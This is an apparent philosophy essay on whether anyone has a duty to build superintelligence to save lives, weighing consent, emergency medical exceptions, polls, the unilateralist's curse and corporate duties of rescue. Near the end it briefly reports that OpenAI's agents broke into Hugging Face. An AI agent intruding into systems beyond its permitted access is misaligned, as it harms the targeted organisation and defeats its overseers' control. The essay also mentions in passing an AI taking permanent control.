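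Jones's result helps the rescue argument. People have good reason to refuse a serious risk of extinction if all they would gain is more wealth. The case for taking the risk is much better if they would otherwise die, which is why premise 3 matters so much. It claims that AI would save lives and that nothing safer would do as well. In a similar model from 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that faster growth can make humanity safer in the long run. A richer world spends more on safety, so it might pass more quickly through the period when it can destroy itself but cannot yet afford enough protection. This gives people who care about future generations a possible reason to want faster growth, though the reason is weaker for AI if that growth comes from the technology that might destroy us.

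### From a longer life to a duty

If launching superintelligence would raise everyone's life expectancy, that would help to show that the launch is permissible, since nobody could complain that we had made her prospects worse for the sake of others. It would not by itself show that anyone is obliged to launch it. Bostrom says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy, partly because nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives. A badly designed pause could move the work to less careful countries or to the military, and a temporary ban might lead to a permanent one.

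An advocate could try to derive a duty from the same contractualist idea. If building advanced AI would give each of us hundreds of extra years on average, with little burden on the company, each of us seems to have a strong complaint against a rule that lets companies decline to build it. This argument is better than any comparison with the pond because it does not depend on an identified victim or an emergency, and each person's expected gain is large.

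But the complaint has to be about what we lose compared with the next best option, and a company that declines to launch today can launch later. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent now and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. At Bostrom's death rate, a ten-year pause would cut life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,023, so each of us could complain of losing 97 years. At the actual death rate, the same pause would raise life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,215, and we could instead complain about a company that launched now. If the risk were only 5 per cent, launching now would be better at either rate. The actual death rate is more realistic for a delay of this length, so at a risk of 20 per cent, people who count only their own years of life should want the company to wait.

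## Can there be a duty to rescue people who have not agreed to the risk?

Nobody has asked most people whether they accept the danger of advanced AI. Premise 6 is that this does not cancel the duty to build it. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Surgeons normally need their patients' agreement, so medicine is a good place to test the premise.

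### The patient who says no

We don't ask a drowning child for permission to pull her out, because we know what she would say. But if an adult Jehovah's Witness in hospital refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds, understands that she may die and is under no pressure, her doctors are not allowed to give her the blood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that valid consent must be informed, voluntary and given by someone capable of deciding. The requirement for consent lets a patient with no medical training overrule any number of experts, even if her treatment would benefit other people or she agreed to it several times before changing her mind.

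A person's veto can also hold when it rests on a mistake. Suppose a man refuses a safe, urgent operation that would prevent a moderate disability because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact, and there is no time to correct him. His refusal is not an informed choice, but medical practice still forbids operating on him by force. Some philosophers think forced treatment can be legitimate in cases like his. If current practice is right, though, advocates of AI cannot dismiss its opponents on the grounds that many of them misunderstand it. Many probably do, which is a reason to explain it to them.

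### The emergency exception

Doctors may sometimes treat people who have not agreed. The General Medical Council's *Decision making and consent*, which guides doctors in the United Kingdom, allows this in an emergency when:

- the patient is unconscious or otherwise unable to decide;
- the doctor cannot find out what the patient would want;
- the treatment is immediately necessary to save the patient's life or prevent a serious deterioration.

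If several treatments would work, the doctor must choose the one that least restricts the patient's freedom, including future choices. Once the patient has recovered enough to understand, the doctor must explain what she did and why.

LSU Law Center's *The Emergency Exception* says doctors may treat patients without consent in an emergency because a reasonable person would not want to go without necessary care just because he was too ill to ask for it. The main abuse it identifies is using the exception to treat chronically ill patients who cannot decide for themselves. These patients need a legal guardian, since their condition leaves time to appoint one.

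Humanity does not meet the first two conditions. Most of the eight billion people whom AI might endanger are awake and can say what they want, and parents can speak for young children. The third condition is harder, because a man who will die of cancer next month does need treatment immediately. But he can consent for himself, and most of the other people, whose consent is missing, are not in an emergency. Ageing will kill them over decades, so their condition is more like a chronic illness, which the exception does not cover.

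Developing AI may not be the least restrictive option, because an AI that took permanent control would end everyone's future choices. Waiting also ends the choices of those who die in the meantime, but everyone else can still decide whether to accept the risk.

Advanced AI would also be untested, so the rules for medical experiments are a closer comparison than the rules for ordinary treatment. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* lets researchers try an unproven treatment on people who cannot agree to it, such as patients who arrive unconscious after a cardiac arrest. Existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and animal studies must support the prospect of direct benefit to the patients. An independent committee monitors the results, and a patient who recovers can leave the trial at any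 time without penalty. The American Medical Association adds the condition that nobody could have foreseen the emergency in time to ask for consent.

These rules give an advocate some support, because they allow experiments on people who have not consented when no satisfactory treatment exists, and none exists for ageing. But everybody can foresee ageing, and nobody could leave a world that contained a superintelligence. The American rule also requires researchers to consult the communities their patients will come from, and to publish the plans and risks, before the trial begins. They have to do this in advance because they cannot consult a patient whose heart has stopped. A company that expects to face an urgent decision about superintelligence has the same reason to raise the question years earlier.

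### Eight billion vetoes

Unlike a doctor, who can treat one patient and not the next, a company cannot launch superintelligence only for people who want it. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks this makes informed consent unsuitable for large engineering projects. In Häggström's account of the dilemma, giving everyone a veto would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people and stop the technological progress that has made us rich. Without a veto, some people bear the risk with no right to opt out, and Hansson thinks it is wrong to call that informed consent.

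Hansson also objects that asking for consent comes too late, because people can only accept or reject a finished plan and have no part in shaping the alternatives. This is a serious problem for AI, since many people who would refuse superintelligence might welcome narrow AI for finding new drugs.

We accept many public decisions without individual consent, such as changes to traffic rules that affect how many people die on the roads. But the Stanford Encyclopedia's account suggests that the need for consent grows as an intervention becomes riskier and more controversial, and as the people carrying it out have more conflicts of interest and less supervision. Building superintelligence would be about as risky and controversial as a project can be, and the companies doing it stand to make a great deal of money and have mostly written their own safety rules.

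### Substitutes for individual consent

The same problem arises in the debate about geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change. If one country sprayed particles into the upper atmosphere, it would change the weather for everyone, including people not yet born, who cannot consent. Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, argues that people who call such projects undemocratic often assume that only explicit consent is enough, because they hold an ideal of democracy in which citizens take a direct part in decisions. Someone who prefers representative democracy may be satisfied if people accept the institutions that decide.

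One substitute for actual consent is implied consent, which we infer from what people have accepted in similar situations. People drive, fly and use chatbots, so perhaps they have accepted the risks of new technology. But a woman who uses a chatbot to write emails has not agreed to a risk to her children's lives. Wong also objects that inferring consent this way requires an objective way to compare risks, which we lack when the probabilities are unknown, and that it leaves the decision to the experts who make the comparison.

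**Hypothetical consent** is the agreement people would give under suitable conditions, for instance if they were well informed and reasonable. The emergency exception relies on it, and so in effect does the comparison with surgery, which tries to show what a person who cared about the length and quality of her own life would choose. Its advantage is that nobody has to be asked. But Wong reports an objection, going back to Ronald Dworkin, that people who would have consented have not in fact consented. If the values behind the imagined choice are good enough to justify the project, we can appeal to them directly, and the imagined consent adds nothing. People also disagree about those values, including what makes a good life and a good society, and some would not want to live for 1,400 years.

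The objection is strongest when we can ask people and they refuse. A reasonable patient might well accept a blood transfusion, but that does not allow doctors to force one on a Jehovah's Witness who refuses it. Häggström expects defenders of a rapid launch to say that people are confused about what they really want, and that the launch would serve their true preferences. He calls this paternalism. He does not reject all paternalism, but he rejects it when it means taking a 95 per cent risk of killing everybody to give people very long lives.

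Häggström concedes that requiring every person's agreement would amount to a ban, which he thinks goes a little too far. He asks instead for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence. In his earlier paper, he wrote that this would take election campaigns centred on the risks of AI and voters who understood those risks, and he thought neither existed. He also argued that people would have a claim to a say even if there were no danger of extinction, because a successful superintelligence would still throw labour markets into chaos and change every part of society.

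He complains that Bostrom's paper on timing "says not a word about consent", and he thinks this suggests an elitist attitude. This is partly unfair, since Bostrom did not claim that his analysis by itself supported any policy. But a reader who takes the comparison with surgery as practical advice needs to know whether the people put at risk have agreed to it, as a patient would before an operation.

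The best objection to majority consent is that I can accept a risk to my own life but not to yours. If two-thirds of the world voted for a launch, about 2.7 billion people would face a risk of death that they had not accepted. Asia has more than half of the world's population, so a bare majority could in principle approve a launch that everyone in Africa, Europe and the Americas opposed. We accept majority rule for taxes partly because constitutions protect citizens from some of what a majority might do, and because a later election can undo the damage, but no later vote could undo a launch that killed everyone.

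**Legitimate public decision.** Wong reports that Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer at first wanted to require informed consent for geoengineering research but later dropped the requirement. They now think a decision is legitimate if it comes from legitimate institutions that represent everyone concerned and respect their moral rights. That would avoid both the veto and the need for a worldwide vote.

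No such institution exists for the whole world. The American government could license or forbid a launch by an American company, but it answers to about 4 per cent of the people who would bear the risk. Many governments at the United Nations represent people who never elected them. An international treaty might be close enough to such an institution, and countries do make binding agreements about dangerous technologies. But the institutions must also respect moral rights, and a treaty could not settle whether imposing a serious risk of death violates those rights.

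### What people say when asked

A group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Their Statement on Superintelligence asks for a prohibition that would last until there is broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and strong public buy-in. Even if scientists agreed that a system was safe, the ban would continue until the public also supported building it.

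The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that published a one-sentence warning in 2023 about extinction from AI, later counted more than 50,000 names. The signatures show that the demand has support across party lines, but not what most people think, since people who disagree with a statement do not sign it.

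The organiser, the Future of Life Institute, also paid for a poll of 2,000 American adults, carried out between 29 September and 5 October 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Sixty-four per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Of all respondents, 30 per cent said never, and 34 per cent said only once someone has confirmed that it can be controlled (Transformer, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*). Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. In the institute's fuller analysis, just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause until safety is proven, although a majority expected superhuman AI to be built anyway.

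Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95 per cent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That is a stretch, because he seems to have subtracted the 5 per cent who do want one from 100, which counts everyone who was unsure or wanted something in between as an opponent. The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said that nobody building these systems had asked humanity whether it approved, and that "we did", but the institute asked 2,000 people in one country.

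The sponsor campaigns for the ban, so the poll's results warrant some caution (Transformer disclosed that the institute also donates to Transformer's publisher). The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), a survey with no such campaign behind it, found that American adults have mixed views about what AI will mean, although that is a broader question than superintelligence. The headline results of the 2025 poll also omit the choice that matters most to the rescue argument. Someone who wants proof of safety may change her mind if her husband would die during the wait, and the results don't show how many people would.

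Even so, the poll is some evidence that most Americans would refuse a risky launch now. It is weaker evidence about what they would say later, because the 34 per cent who wanted confirmation of safety and the 36 per cent who chose neither answer did not reject superintelligence for good.

### People who want the risk taken

Refusing a launch may harm people other than those who voted against it. In the earlier example, a launch with a 40 per cent risk of killing everyone would still give a man with ten years left another eight on average. If the majority refuses, he loses that chance because other people have more to lose than he does. Patients with motor neurone disease or untreatable cancer could make the same complaint with more urgency.

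We should not discount desperate people's wishes on the ground that they cannot choose freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. Some philosophers think his consent is involuntary because none of his options is decent, but this would mean that a rich woman who must take an unpleasant drug or die cannot consent to it either, which is absurd. However, we would be more confident that the man wanted to take part if researchers gave him the drug whether or not he joined. Similarly, someone who supports superintelligence because she cannot afford existing medicines has a better claim to those medicines than to superintelligence.

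It is also odd to use consent to deny other people treatment. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse blood for herself, but she may not stop doctors from giving it to another patient. A healthy majority that forbids AI might seem to be denying treatment to the sick in the same way.

A transfusion does not endanger the patient in the next bed, but some treatments could. Suppose a patient wanted an experimental therapy that used a live virus, and the virus could escape and kill everyone on the ward. He could accept the risk for himself, but the others would be entitled to object. They could not reasonably object to every risk, however small. Nobody may demand that ambulances keep to the speed limit because speeding carries a one in 100,000 chance of an accident. Polio vaccination also puts others at a small risk, since a few neighbours of vaccinated children have caught the disease from a vaccine they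 never agreed to. The objection gets stronger as the danger grows. Some forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at only about 0.4 per cent, but that is still 400 times the chance of an accident in the ambulance example.

Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that the consent of states and their citizens to solar geoengineering can be overridden, given the worsening climate and the lack of action. An advocate of AI could make the same argument about developing it to combat ageing. If refusing would condemn millions to avoidable deaths, it is reasonable to ask those who refuse for their reasons. "I do not want to be killed" is a good reason if the risk of being killed by AI is 5 per cent, but not if it is one in a billion.

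### Rescuing a town that does not want rescue

Armies sometimes intervene in other countries to stop massacres, and their bombs may kill some of the people they came to save. Jeff McMahan has argued that people who stand to gain from such an intervention may have to bear more of its risk than bystanders. Linda Eggert disagrees, arguing that the prospect of benefiting does not weaken anyone's protection against being harmed by the rescuers.

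If McMahan is right, AI developers may impose more risk on people who stand to gain than on strangers who do not. Neither view allows a rescuer to ignore what the people in danger want. If most people in a besieged town sent word that they would rather face the besiegers than a rescuing army's bombs, it is hard to see how the army could have a duty to attack, and it probably should not attack at all. If nobody can get a message out, the army has to guess what they want, as a doctor does with an unconscious patient.

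Now suppose 95 of every 100 townspeople beg for help and five want the army to stay away. Most of us would think the army is permitted to attack. This is the strongest case for relying on majority consent, because the army can't respect everyone's wishes. Attacking endangers the five against their will, while staying away abandons the 95.

But the five are already in danger from the siege. A healthy woman of 30 who opposes superintelligence can expect to live for decades without it, so she is more like someone in a village outside the siege lines, where some of the bombs will fall. An advocate can answer that old age endangers her too, and that she will be glad of the rescue when she is 80. That may be true, but she is entitled to choose at 30 to wait for a safer rescue.

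### When one developer decides for everyone

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg showed why a developer should not skip asking people just because it has the best information, has weighed the dangers honestly and is confident that they will benefit. This is a bad way to decide even if every developer is honest. They call the problem the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose ten developers could each launch a superintelligence, and a launch would be a disaster. Each studies the evidence carefully and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging the launch safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them launches in error is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. With 20 developers it is about 88 per cent. This can happen even if nobody is greedy or careless, because it takes only one developer who is too optimistic.

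If a launch needed the agreement of at least six of the ten, the chance of a mistaken launch would drop to about one in 6,800. In practice the drop would be much smaller, because the developers read the same papers, use similar methods and hire each other's staff, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If they always erred together, the chance would be 10 per cent under either rule. Voting also helps only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

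Giving everyone a veto would stop good projects as well as bad ones. Suppose a launch would be safe, but any of ten parties could block it. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there would be about a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them would block it.

Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that people who can each act alone defer more to the group's judgement. If a developer finds that nine others with similar evidence have declined to launch, it should take that as a sign that it has missed something. A duty to build advanced AI would make a mistaken launch likely if each capable developer had to launch as soon as it thought a launch was justified. A duty to act on a shared decision would avoid this problem.

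### A duty to ask

A doctor who discovers that a conscious patient has a treatable disease must tell him about the treatment and its risks, and she must not treat him without his consent. If he refuses, she has no duty to treat him, though she should be ready to discuss it again.

Missing consent affects the supposed duty to build advanced AI in much the same way. If the risk to other people were as small as the risk from an ambulance, nobody would need to ask them, and the duty would still hold. Most current estimates put the risk far too high for that. The remaining duty is to ask people before building, which includes telling them honestly how large the danger may be and what narrow AI could do for them instead. If they refuse, those who would have benefited lose something, but a company that respects the refusal does not wrong them.

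The advocate's best reply is that asking takes time. If a superintelligence that could end all deaths were ready today, about 124 million people would die during a two-year consultation. But nobody has such a system, and governments can put the question to voters while researchers work on safety. A company that asks nobody until its system is ready, and then says there is no time, is responsible for the lack of time.

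## How much can the duty ask, and who would owe it?

Premise 6 also includes the claim that the burden on the rescuer does not cancel the duty. Suppose enough people had agreed to the risk, and advanced AI would cure the sick. About 7,000 people die every hour. If an AI researcher owes them what Singer's passer-by owes the child in the pond, it is hard to see how she may stop work at the end of the day.

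### When a duty asks too much

Under the strong version of Singer's principle, she would have to keep working until another hour meant sacrificing something as important as the lives it might save. An engineer who builds bridges would have to retrain and join her. Many philosophers think a moral principle that requires this much must be false, an argument known as the demandingness objection.

The American philosopher Shelly Kagan rejects the ordinary belief that we may do less good than we can when doing more would demand too much of us. In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), he argued that nobody had found a good defence of it. He had already shown a problem with appealing to the size of the sacrifice. If a man may let a stranger die rather than spend $10,000 because the money matters so much to him, the same reason would seem to let him kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000. In both cases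 somebody dies and the man is $10,000 better off. The obvious reply is that killing is worse than letting die, but then the sacrifice alone does not explain why he may keep his money, and Kagan doubts that anyone has justified the distinction.

Those of us who accept the distinction can still learn from the uncle that a personal burden can excuse us from helping people but rarely excuses us for seriously endangering them. A company that would lose money by waiting for better safety measures cannot use that loss to justify launching early.

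Liam Murphy, in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), limits each person's duty to a fair share, meaning what they would have to give up if everyone did their part. That share does not grow when others do nothing. Suppose a hundred neighbours could save a village by giving £1,000 each, and only twenty give. Singer would tell the twenty to keep giving, whereas Murphy would let them stop at £1,000. His limit is attractive for charity but not for rescuing people in front of us. If two children are drowning and one of the two adults present walks off, Murphy's principle does not require the other to save both children, though hardly anyone would excuse her for leaving one.

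Garrett Cullity, in *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004), argues that our reasons for helping people also limit how much we must help. We want to save a stranger's life partly because it will contain friendships, music and projects he cares about, most of which do nothing for people in need. If it were wrong for anyone to enjoy such things while others were dying, the stranger's interest in having them could hardly oblige us to help him. Cullity concludes that a duty to save lives must leave people free to live such lives, though he still thinks rich people should give up many luxuries.

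Cullity's argument fits the hopes for AI rather well, because Bostrom's 1,400 extra years would hardly be worth having if people had to spend them all on rescuing each other. Someone could still reply that we save a drowning man because he will otherwise drown, whatever he plans to do afterwards.

### A researcher with a conscience

These three views differ on how much an AI researcher may keep for herself, but we can estimate how much her work might help others. Suppose 10,000 researchers are five years away from advanced AI, and their rate of progress is proportional to their number. One more researcher would bring it about 4.4 hours closer. If the AI were certain to end all deaths, she would save about 31,000 people, far more than a doctor could hope to save.

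The figure is much smaller under less generous assumptions. If she turned the job down, the company would hire the next candidate, who might be 98 per cent as good. Her contribution would then be about 620 lives, or 31 if the AI had only a one in ten chance of preventing half of all deaths. At GiveWell's estimate of $4,000 per life, she could expect to save 31 people by giving $124,000 to programmes that supply malaria medicine, without speeding up a dangerous technology. An engineer on an AI company's salary could probably give that much within a few years.

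She also would not wrong the people whom the AI might have saved. In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, Miller follows Elizabeth Anscombe in holding that a rescuer who can save only one of two people may save either without wronging the other, and wrongs both only if he does nothing.

The duty would be hardest on a researcher who thinks the work is dangerous. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, he believed there was more than a 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. If he had a duty to build advanced AI, he did wrong by leaving.

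The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work to support his family, hears of a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses the job, a more zealous researcher will take it. Utilitarians, who want us to produce the greatest total happiness, seem bound to tell George to accept. Williams thought this advice attacked George's integrity by treating his deepest commitments as just one more item in the calculation.

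An advocate could object that conscience normally gives way when a life is at stake. In Britain, a doctor may refuse on grounds of conscience to take part in an abortion unless it is necessary to save the woman's life. This is a good objection to the view that conscience always wins. But the doctor has a patient who will die without her, and she chose a profession that includes emergencies. Nobody requires people with her beliefs to become gynaecologists. Coxon had no such patient, and other people could do his job.

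His objection was also more than a personal scruple. If Lazar is right that we should judge someone who risks killing people by the probabilities he sincerely and sanely believes, a researcher who puts the danger at 10 per cent would be doing something seriously wrong, given what he believes, if he helped to bring it about. Telling him he must help because others put the danger at 0.4 per cent means telling him to act on evidence he does not believe.

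### What a company could plead

An AI company has no family life to sacrifice, and it expects to be paid for the rescue. Frowe excuses a rescuer only when the cost is unreasonable, and a company that profits from building advanced AI bears no cost on balance. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the largest such offering in history. Investors may lose their money if the technology disappoints, but they chose to take that risk.

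Profit also makes a duty to build largely unnecessary, because companies will do profitable work without being obliged to. A duty would matter more for unprofitable work, such as treating people who cannot pay or taking an extra year to make safety improvements that customers would never notice.

Business ethicists have argued about such a duty in the case of AIDS drugs, which millions of people in sub-Saharan Africa needed and could not afford. Dunfee (2006), in *Do Firms with Unique Competencies for Rescuing Victims of Human Catastrophes*, claims that a company with a unique ability to rescue the victims of a catastrophe must devote substantial resources to its best efforts to help them. He sets a minimum, which is the largest of four sums:

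- what the company spent on social projects in the past year;
- what its five-year trend in such spending implies;
- the average for its industry;
- the national average.

A company in financial trouble may spend less, and it may continue other social projects if the case for them is equally compelling.

Suppose a company spent $20 million on social projects last year, its trend implies $25 million, its industry averages $30 million and the national average for a company of its size is $15 million. Under Dunfee's rule it owes at least $30 million, the highest of these figures. Oddly, a company that has been generous in the past can owe more than an equally capable one that has been stingy. The sums come from budgets for social projects, so the minimum is a small part of what a large company spends, and it would not oblige an AI company to stake its whole business on a new technology.

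Dunfee's duty also covers abilities a company already has. The drug companies had medicines for AIDS, and an AI company has models that can help with drug research. On his view, it might have to give malaria researchers free use of them. That is a substantial duty, and the drug company Merck did something comparable in 1987, when it began giving away its medicine for river blindness, a disease that mostly affects poor people.

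Chang (2006), in *Who's in the Business of Saving Lives?*, denies that drug companies have any special duty. She accepts that there is probably a duty to save lives in poor countries, but thinks nobody has justified assigning it to one industry. She argues that if a company must save lives because it can do so easily, then every company with healthy profits must too, since money also saves lives. Making life-saving products doesn't set drug companies apart, because food saves lives in a famine and drink does in a drought. She also rejects the argument that drug companies have a special duty because they benefit from publicly funded research, since many other industries do too, including computing.

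Her argument works better against the claim that drug companies in general are special than against Dunfee's claim about unique abilities. When a company holds the patent on the only drug that works, the patient depends on that company in a way that a hungry person does not depend on one hamburger chain. Other companies could make the drug, but the law stops them. This is close to what Miller means by a victim being uniquely vulnerable to a rescuer.

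No single AI company is needed to develop advanced AI, because several are trying to build it and the others could continue if one dropped out. But if only one company had a system able to cure a disease, it would have a duty to share the cure, or at least to sell it at a price that patients or their governments could afford.

### Several people on the beach

Miller's account of cases with several possible rescuers fits the AI industry better. When many people on a beach could save a drowning bather, he thinks the duty initially falls on the whole group, which must divide it fairly. They might draw straws to decide who swims out, or two might row a boat that a third pushes into the water. Justice then requires each to do his part. But if the group picks Darren only because the others are prejudiced against people like him, justice does not require him to go.

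Suppose five people could save five bathers, and each should save one, but four of the five turn away. Miller does not think the remaining rescuer has a duty of justice to save all five. He compares two men who borrow a car and damage it. If one refuses to pay his half of the repair bill, the other does not owe the whole amount. After saving one bather, the remaining rescuer may still have a humanitarian duty to save the others if the burden on her is reasonable, but nobody may force her to. The people she leaves in the water can claim to have been wronged only by the four who turned away.

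Many readers will think this view too lenient toward the fifth rescuer. A drowning man wants someone to pull him out, and it hardly helps him that others would be responsible for the injustice of his death. Miller partly answers this objection by granting that the fifth rescuer would be at fault if she left him. The remaining duty is much like the one Singer describes, except that nobody may enforce it.

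If societies have a duty to find cures for the diseases that kill most people, on Miller's view no company or scientist has a duty to do any particular part of the work until somebody divides it fairly. Stephanie Collins, a philosopher Miller cites, doubts that an unorganised crowd can have a duty at all, but thinks its members have a duty to organise themselves. On either view, the companies and scientists first have to talk to each other about how to share the work.

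Each additional company that races to build advanced AI may increase the danger, whereas extra rescuers do no harm on most beaches. A fair division of the duty might therefore assign one group to build, others to test what it builds, and others not to build at all. Companies could find this hard to arrange without their governments, since competition law makes many agreements between rivals illegal.

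Governments and taxpayers could easily afford their share. *Reason for Rescue*, a dissertation on beneficence, argues that relieving distant suffering is the work of collective bodies that set policy, and that individuals owe their duties to those bodies. Even at $10,000 per life, preventing the 3.8 million child deaths that would not happen in rich countries would cost $38 billion a year, or $38 for each of the richest billion people. Funding advanced AI at the $500 billion a year assumed earlier would cost each of them $500. Neither sum is too demanding for most of them, and Murphy's limit would not excuse them from paying.

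But investors are already paying for advanced AI, and few are paying for the children, so a taxpayer who wants to do her fair share has more reason to start with the $38. A government also has to decide what companies may do to the rest of its citizens, and making that decision costs very little money.

### If somebody else will build it anyway

People in the industry often say that somebody will build advanced AI whatever they do. If so, they may have no duty of rescue to build it themselves. You may stay on the beach if a better swimmer is already halfway to a drowning bather, and Miller says that a person has no obligation when his help would be redundant. Singer argues that we still have a duty when others *could* help, which is consistent with this because he is thinking of cases where those others do nothing.

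If other companies would build the same AI just as soon, no particular company has a duty to build it. In practice, one company's absence would probably cause some delay. If the AI would end all deaths, about 5.2 million people would die during a one-month delay. The company would still have a duty, but only to those people, not to all 62 million who die each year.

Companies also use the claim to defend the danger they create, arguing that the danger would exist without them, so they are not making things worse. The claim is less useful here, because what others would have done can make my help unnecessary but does not normally permit me to harm someone. A burglar cannot defend himself by pointing out that another gang was planning to rob the same house that night. A company has a better defence if its involvement makes the whole industry safer, but that is no longer an argument about rescuing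 the sick.

A company cannot both take credit for the many lives its AI would save and deny responsibility for the danger because the AI would have been built anyway. If the AI would arrive at about the same time without the company, the company can take credit for very few of those lives. If the AI would arrive much later without the company, the company is responsible for creating much of the danger sooner.

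One company's pace also probably affects how fast others build, because companies speed up when they see their rivals speeding up. Anthropic wants to lead the industry and set an example of safe practice that others will copy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that its rivals copy the racing too. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, concedes this in a footnote but thinks the example would be less powerful.

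### How much danger must other people accept?

The duty would require sacrifices from the people whom advanced AI would endanger as well as from rescuers, so the demandingness objection applies to both groups.

A healthy person can save a stranger by donating a kidney. About one donor in 10,000 dies from the operation in the United States, and hardly anyone thinks we have to donate. The most successful forecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.4 per cent, which is 40 times the donor's risk. If AI arriving a year sooner would save 62 million people out of eight billion, about 129 people would share the danger for each person saved. Each of them would accept 40 times the donor's risk to save, on average, a 129th as many lives. If developing AI faster brought the cures thirty years closer, about four people would share the danger for each person saved. That is a much better ratio of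 benefit to risk, but still far worse than the donor's.

Risk is only one reason donating a kidney is optional. The operation is painful, recovery takes weeks, and many people think nobody else has a claim on their organs. People endangered by AI might also benefit from it, while a kidney donor does not benefit from the donation. These differences make the comparison rough, but they would have to matter a great deal to make a much larger sacrifice compulsory when the smaller one is optional.

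States have sometimes required people to accept far more. About 380,000 of the nearly six million people who served in the British armed forces in the Second World War died, roughly one in fifteen, and many of them were conscripts. An advocate could say that disease is a worse threat than any army, but Parliament decided on conscription and answered to the conscripts' families, it did not conscript children, and the enemy was already threatening the country. Even then, around 60,000 people registered as conscientious objectors, and tribunals gave many of them civilian or non-combatant work instead.

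If the endangered have no duty to accept the risk, can anyone else have a duty to impose it on them? The trolley problem suggests that we may sometimes impose a harm on someone who has no duty to accept it. Most people think the bystander may turn the trolley towards the man on the side track to save the five, though few think the man would have to throw himself in front of it.

Suppose the person on the side track has a switch of his own and can send the trolley back toward the five. If he has no duty to die for them, perhaps he may use it. In that case, if Frowe is right that the bystander must turn the trolley, she has a duty to do something that he may rightly undo. This is strange but not contradictory, since two people in the water may both rightly swim for the only lifebelt.

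The duty becomes much harder to accept if it is enforceable. On Miller's view, other people may force a reluctant rescuer to act. If building advanced AI were an enforceable duty, a government could rightly force a company to build it, while the people it endangered could rightly stop the company. To avoid this conflict, an advocate must either give up the claim that the duty is enforceable or show that the endangered people have to accept the risk. People do have to accept the risk from a speeding ambulance, because the danger to each of them is tiny, so there could well be a duty to impose a risk about that small. If the risk is 0.4 per cent, or the 5 per cent that the median AI researcher estimated, an advocate would have to explain why people who may refuse to donate a kidney must accept it.

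### If you help, help properly

A company could accept all this and answer that it is building advanced AI by choice rather than out of duty. The question is then how it must build it. Theron Pummer, who together with Gordon-Solmon criticised Frowe's argument, develops a relevant idea in *The Rules of Rescue* (2023).

In Joe Horton's example, two children are about to die in a collapsing building. You can save one or both, but either way the building will crush your arms. You may stay outside, because nobody has to give up both arms for a stranger. But if you go in, you must save both children, since saving the second would not injure you any further. Pummer calls this a conditional requirement. You need not help at all, but if you do, you must do it in the better way.

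This lets Pummer say that we have wide freedom to spend our lives and money as we like, but that it can still be wrong to support a charity that saves one person when the same donation would save ten. A review of *The Rules of Rescue* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that he relies heavily on our reactions to invented cases, so his explanations have limited value for readers who react differently.

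On this view, an AI company that could have built the same system more safely cannot excuse itself by saying that it did not have to build the system at all. If it justifies the project as a way to help the sick, it should at least direct its systems to the diseases that kill the most people when that requires no greater sacrifice than directing them elsewhere.

The requirement is weaker when the better way demands a greater sacrifice. If you would also lose your legs by saving the second child, you may save only one. A company might similarly say that it would spend a year on safety if it could afford to. But the second child was in danger before you arrived, whereas the company creates the danger that more safety work would reduce. As with the rich uncle, having to make a sacrifice is a much worse excuse for harming people than for failing to help them.

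Conditional requirements also have an awkward consequence. A man who is willing to lose his arms to save one child, but won't carry the second, can avoid doing wrong by staying outside and letting both die. We would much rather he went in and saved one child, even though that would be wrong. This problem mostly disappears with advanced AI, because a careless builder can leave people worse off than if it had never started. If a company is unwilling to build carefully, we should want it to do nothing.

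### What the developers say

Amodei (2026) has come closest to treating the failure to build AI as a wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he wrote that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves it to authoritarian powers, and that building too fast is reckless. He explained that the matter is personal because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago.

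Depriving people of a benefit leaves them worse off than they could have been, but it doesn't always wrong them. Amodei called on the industry to slow down, though his history might have led people to expect him to demand speed. He did so partly because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with China. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

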